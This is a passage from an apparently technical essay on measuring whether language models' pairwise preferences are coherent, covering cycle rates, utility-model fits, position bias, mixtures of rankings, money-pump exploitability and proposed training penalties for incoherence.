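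The fitted model gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate the strong condition. A good fit therefore does not show that the choices meet that condition.

Mazeika and colleagues report three scores, shown here for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for a simulated chooser that answers at random.

| Score | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Utility model accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% |
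| Log probability of a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

Average confidence is the share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair. Random answers score above 50 percent because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly.

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the fitted model predicts the majority choice. The model always predicts the option with the higher mean, so accuracy measures only how well one ranking matches the majority choices, regardless of the size of each majority.

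The cycle score is harder to interpret. If the logarithm has base 10, random answers form cycles 33 percent of the time and GPT-4o's answers 2.5 percent. If it is a natural logarithm, the figures are 62 and 20 percent. Neither figure for random answers matches the 25 percent expected when a single coin flip decides each pair. Ties may explain the difference, since 18 percent of pairs tie when each pair gets 20 flips. The cycle rate is then 14 percent if a tie counts as no preference, and 40 percent if it can count as a preference in either direction.

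The claim that coherence rises with scale rests on comparisons across models. Accuracy correlates at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and cycles fall below 1 percent for the largest models. Because the correlation uses exam scores, it shows that more capable models have higher accuracy, whatever their size.

Other results suggest that the scale captures something real. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each gave highly correlated utilities across seven languages and several framings and option labels. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. But the utilities being correlated are averages, so the correlations would also be high if the same mix of characters answered every version of the questions.

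The finding is also disputed. *Revealed Rationality* cites later stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, which found substantial remaining incoherence.

### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

Averaging over option order affects all these scores. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model which answers "A" in both orders is expressing indifference. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Utility models also predicted held-out choices much better after averaging.

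A fixed bonus for the first option would produce the same results. The model would follow its preference when the difference in value between the options is larger than the bonus, and pick "A" when it is smaller. Averaging would improve the fit because it cancels the bonus. If this is the explanation, the model could prefer the car to $3,000, but too weakly to overcome the bonus.

Researchers could test this by adding a third answer, "no preference". An indifferent model should choose it when comparing the car with the $3,000, while a model with a weak preference and a strong position bias might not.

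### What a better fit can mean

An accuracy of 92 percent rules out arbitrary choices, because majority choices that followed no order would score about 50 percent, however confident the model was. But accuracy can rise from one model to the next for several reasons.

With the earlier weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the three characters produce a majority cycle, so no ranking can match more than two of the three majorities. If the first character's weight rises to 0.51 and the others fall to 0.29 and 0.20, the ranking x, y, z matches all three. The best possible accuracy rises from 67 to 100 percent, although the other two characters still give 49 percent of the answers. Average confidence barely changes, from 66.7 to 67.3 percent.

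Sharper answers have a similar effect. Suppose a chooser follows a fixed ranking but picks the better option 55 percent of the time. With 20 answers per pair and ties broken at random, the sample majority is right for 67 percent of pairs, and 22 percent of triples form cycles. If the chooser has the same ranking but picks the better option 80 percent of the time, the majority is right for 99.8 percent of pairs and 0.2 percent of triples form cycles. Larger models give more confident answers, so part of the trend could come from sharper answers.

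Coherence scores also depend on which outcomes are compared. Almost any character would rather receive $500,000 than $10, and none is likely to favour an asteroid impact. If a model's characters agreed on 84 percent of pairs and the majorities on the other 16 percent followed no order, a utility model would still reach about 92 percent accuracy.

Finally, the model may have a single ranking that it follows more reliably. Examining the pairs that this ranking predicts wrongly would help separate this explanation from the others. If the model has a single noisy scale, its choices on those pairs should split close to 50–50. A large majority in the wrong direction would count against this explanation.

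### Cycle rates for models used as judges

Developers also use language models as judges to compare two answers to a question and pick the better one. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judges on long answers to open-ended questions. Each judge made every comparison three times at temperature 0, and the majority verdict was used. GPT-4o's judgments formed cycles in 4.7 percent of the triples tested, compared with 12.2 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

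The cycle rates are a poor measure of how good the judgments are. All three models agreed with human preferences 68 to 69 percent of the time, although Gemini produced three times as many cycles as GPT-4o.

The order in which researchers show the options can create or hide cycles. A judge that always picks the first answer produces a cycle if the pairs are A or B, B or C, and C or A, but not if the last pair is A or C. Jahan and colleagues illustrate their test with pairs in the circular order. If they also presented the pairs to the models that way, position bias could account for some of the cycles. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4o's accuracy least and Gemini's most, and GPT-4o also had the lowest cycle rate and Gemini the highest, but three models are too few to settle whether position bias contributed.

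Earlier work shows that position bias and high transitivity scores can occur together. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models compare pairs of answer options from 1,140 four-option exam questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The models chose the same option in both orders for only 67 to 83 percent of pairs. Yet their transitivity scores, calculated separately for each order, were between 89 and 97, compared with 59.4 for random answers. GPT-4o had the lowest score on both measures.

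*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of five-item sets that contain no cycle. When ten older models compared summaries directly, the shares ranged from 82.5 to 96.2 percent. When the models reasoned first, the share fell for all ten, and for Llama 2 7B it fell from 88.3 to 42.6 percent. One proposed explanation is that each piece of reasoning may apply a different standard, which resembles the idea of several characters. The direct answers may also have looked more orderly than they were, because Llama 2 7B gave the same answer for only 57.5 percent of pairs when the order of the two summaries was swapped.

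These scores are not comparable with one another, because random answers score differently on each measure:

| Measure | Result for coin flips |
|---|---|
| Cyclic share of all triples | 25% |
| Cyclic share, leaving out triples where the option common to the first two comparisons wins both | 33% |
| Cyclic share, leaving out triples where that option wins both or loses both | 50% |
| Share of five-item sets without a cycle | 11.7% |
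| Transitivity score used by Zhao and colleagues | 59.4 |

Jahan and colleagues' table of testable triples suggests that their measure is the one with a chance level of 33 percent. If so, a cycle rate of 15.3 percent is a little under half of what coin flips would give.

### Scores for separate axioms

Buchanan and Foster score several requirements of rational choice separately, using investments that differ in expected return and risk. They report that models score at or near perfect on transitivity, on preferring investments with a higher return and lower risk, and on responding smoothly to gradual changes. Models score lowest on treating identical options alike and on ignoring irrelevant alternatives. Ignoring irrelevant alternatives means that adding a clearly worse investment does not change the relative odds of choosing the other two.

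The scoring contributes to this contrast. The transitivity score for a triple is either 0 or 1, and it changes only if a majority flips. The score for identical options falls with any imbalance. A model that picks one of two identical investments 55 percent of the time scores 0.90, but a five-point shift between two different options can change transitivity only if the pair is almost tied. Raising the temperature improves the score for identical options because it brings the two probabilities closer together.

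The transitivity score leaves out triples in which the shared option wins or loses both of its comparisons, so coin flips would score 50 percent. Near-perfect scores are far above that, but the task makes transitivity easy. Buchanan and Foster model the value of an investment as

V = μ − βR

where μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return and β measures risk aversion. Suppose a model had many decisive characters that differed only in β. As β rises, the preference between any two investments can switch at most once. Whatever the character with the median β prefers, everyone on at least one side of it prefers too, so the majorities follow that character's ranking. However many characters there were, their pooled choices could not form a cycle.

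### What each metric would report

The table shows the main metrics for five simple choosers, given many answers per pair, pooled over both orders except where noted. The strong-condition deficit is corrected for sampling noise. Response patterns come from three questions in one conversation.

| Chooser | Cycle rate | Strong-condition deficit | Mixture test | Utility fit | Response patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
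| One ranking with equal noise | Near 0, because majorities follow the ranking | About 0, because the strong condition holds | Passes, because a mixture can copy the noise | High, but lower if many pairs are close | Some cycles, as many as independent errors produce |
| Mixture of rankings | Any rate, depending on the weights | Often positive, but 0 for two opposite rankings | Always passes | High if one character dominates or most agree | No cycles if one character answers throughout; often many if it changes |
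| Always the same cycle | 100%, because every link is certain | 1 or 0, because win rates tie and the order used is arbitrary | Fails, because the three links add up to 3 | At most two of three choices | The same cycle every time |
| Coin flips | 25%, from chance majorities | About 0, because all probabilities are one half | Passes, at the centre of the polytope | About 50% accuracy | All eight patterns equally often, so 25% cycles |
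| Always picks the first option | Pooled, only ties; in one order, 0 or 100% depending on the layout | Pooled, 0, because all probabilities are one half | Pooled, passes for the same reason | Pooled, no majorities to predict; in one order, can be perfect | Set by the layout; choices reverse when the options swap places |

Four of the five choosers, including the two with no preferences, pass the mixture test. Cycle rate and utility fit can distinguish coin flips from a single ranking, but not a single ranking from a mixture with a dominant character. Response patterns can distinguish a single ranking from such a mixture only if the character lasts for more than one question.

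### Can someone exploit a mixture?

The classic argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose a chooser prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and owns x. A trader offers z for x plus a small fee, then y for z plus a fee, then x for y plus a fee. The chooser accepts each trade because it prefers what it receives, and ends up with x again, minus three fees. Buchanan and Foster point out that if a language model makes such trades for someone, that person bears the loss.

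A mixture of consistent characters can lose money in the same way if the character changes between trades. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the model accepts the three trades with probabilities 0.60, 0.75 and 0.65, so it accepts all three in a row with probability 0.29. The table compares this with other choosers. It also gives the average number of offers needed to complete the circle if the trader can repeat an offer after a refusal. The fee is small enough not to affect the choice.

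| Chooser | Accepts all three in a row | Offers per circle |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same cycle | 100% | 3 |
| Characters weighted 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, new one for each offer | 29% | 4.5 |
| Same characters weighted 0.60, 0.25, 0.15, new one for each offer | 26% | 5.0 |
| Coin flips | 12.5% | 6 |
| Fixed ranking with 10% errors | 8% | 12.2 |
| One decisive character throughout | 0% | Never completes it |

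When three characters have weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the majority choices in the pooled data follow a ranking, but the model is almost as easy to exploit as one with a majority cycle. Even a chooser with a fixed ranking eventually loses money if it sometimes makes mistakes and a trader can keep offering it trades. The cycle rate in pooled data is therefore a poor measure of how easily a model can be exploited.

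A character that lasts for a whole conversation protects the model only within that conversation. If the model manages the same assets across many conversations, a trader can wait for a different character each time.

A model without a single ranking can still avoid trading in a circle if it trades only when all its characters prefer the new option. Each trade would then give every character an option it ranks higher, so no series of trades could return to its starting point. But this rule can block useful trades. In the example, at least one character objects to any given swap, so the model would never trade.

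### One ranking or several?

Whether a mixture of characters is a fault depends on what the model is for. Someone who delegates purchases or other decisions to a model needs to know what it will choose, which is harder if its character changes from one decision to the next. For such tasks, developers have good reason to aim for one ranking, ideally the user's own.

The case for several rankings is stronger on questions where reasonable people disagree. A model that applies one moral ranking to millions of conversations gives that ranking far more influence than any individual has. A model could instead represent several legitimate rankings. It could describe the competing views or ask which priorities to apply, and then follow the chosen ranking consistently. It need not pick a character at random for each answer, since a user who gets one character's verdict can't tell that another would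 have disagreed.

The two aims are easy to confuse, as an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues shows. They wanted to replace a model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly, so they used a language model to simulate citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. Six simulated citizens voted on each question, and they trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the vote shares. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

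But a model that matched the shares exactly would answer each question like a randomly chosen citizen. If four of six citizens prefer x, it would pick x two thirds of the time. The training target is therefore a mixture, and if the citizens' majority preferences form a cycle, the model's most frequent choices will form the same cycle. The training could give the model a single utility scale only if the votes happened to fit one.

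### Penalising incoherence in training

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes measuring and penalising incoherence during training. His penalties cover probability estimates, purchases within a budget and investments under uncertainty. They need no human labels, because a program can generate the questions and check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

The effect on a mixture depends on which answers the program checks together. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers should be consistent across roles. Characters tied to assigned roles could therefore remain. But he also counts inconsistencies between different wordings of the same problem, so the penalties would discourage characters that appear when the wording changes. The penalties would also discourage characters that change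 at random within a role.

A similar penalty on pairwise choices would tend to favour the most common character. Suppose a new character is drawn for each answer, and the penalty is the expected share of three-question rounds whose answers form a cycle. With character weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, that share is 32.75 percent. It falls to 32.59 percent if one percentage point of weight moves from the third character to the first, and rises to 32.89 percent if a point moves the other way. Training that reduced the penalty as quickly as possible would therefore keep adding weight to the first character, whether or not its values were better.

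If one character answered the whole round, the penalty would be zero from the start, so it would not lead training to remove any of the characters.

A penalty can also reach zero for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that always chose the alphabetically first option would never produce a cycle. Andrews accepts that a fully coherent model could have terrible goals, and he proposes the penalties only to supplement other training signals. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning personas such as "economist" made models' budget choices substantially less consistent.

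### Reporting practices

Researchers can make coherence scores much more informative without collecting more data by reporting each score separately for every wording, option order and set of items, and then again after pooling. A model that fails only after pooling may have several consistent rankings, while one that passes only after pooling may still make incoherent choices within each condition. Researchers should also report the temperature, the average confidence, how they treated ties and the score that random answers would get.

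Measuring response patterns requires new data. Researchers can ask all three questions about a triple in one conversation, with unrelated questions in between, and ask each question twice to estimate the error rate. They can then compare the number of cycles with the number they get when they ask the questions in separate conversations. Fewer cycles within a conversation would suggest that one character lasts throughout.

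A model's choices may be consistent only because they follow its earlier answers in the conversation. To check this, researchers can insert earlier answers that they wrote themselves. If the model's later choices fit the invented answers, the consistency comes from the text of the conversation and not from a lasting character.

A study can report how far the choices are from fitting each explanation, instead of a pass or a fail. The table does this for two sets of probabilities used earlier. Each entry is the smallest amount for which the set could fit the explanation if no probability changed by more than that amount.

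| Explanation | P(x,y) = 0.65, P(y,z) = 0.75, P(x,z) = 0.40 | P(x,y) = 0.90, P(y,z) = 0.90, P(x,z) = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Thurstone model with free variances | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| One ranking, with error rates of at most one half | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mixture of rankings without errors | 0 | 0.03 |

Both sets are equally far from the Bradley–Terry model, so a score based only on that model would be the same for both. The other distances show that the first set fits a mixture exactly and the second fits a single ranking with errors. With more options, flexible explanations will usually fit the data more closely simply because they allow more patterns. Researchers should therefore also compare how well each explanation predicts pairs left out of the fit.
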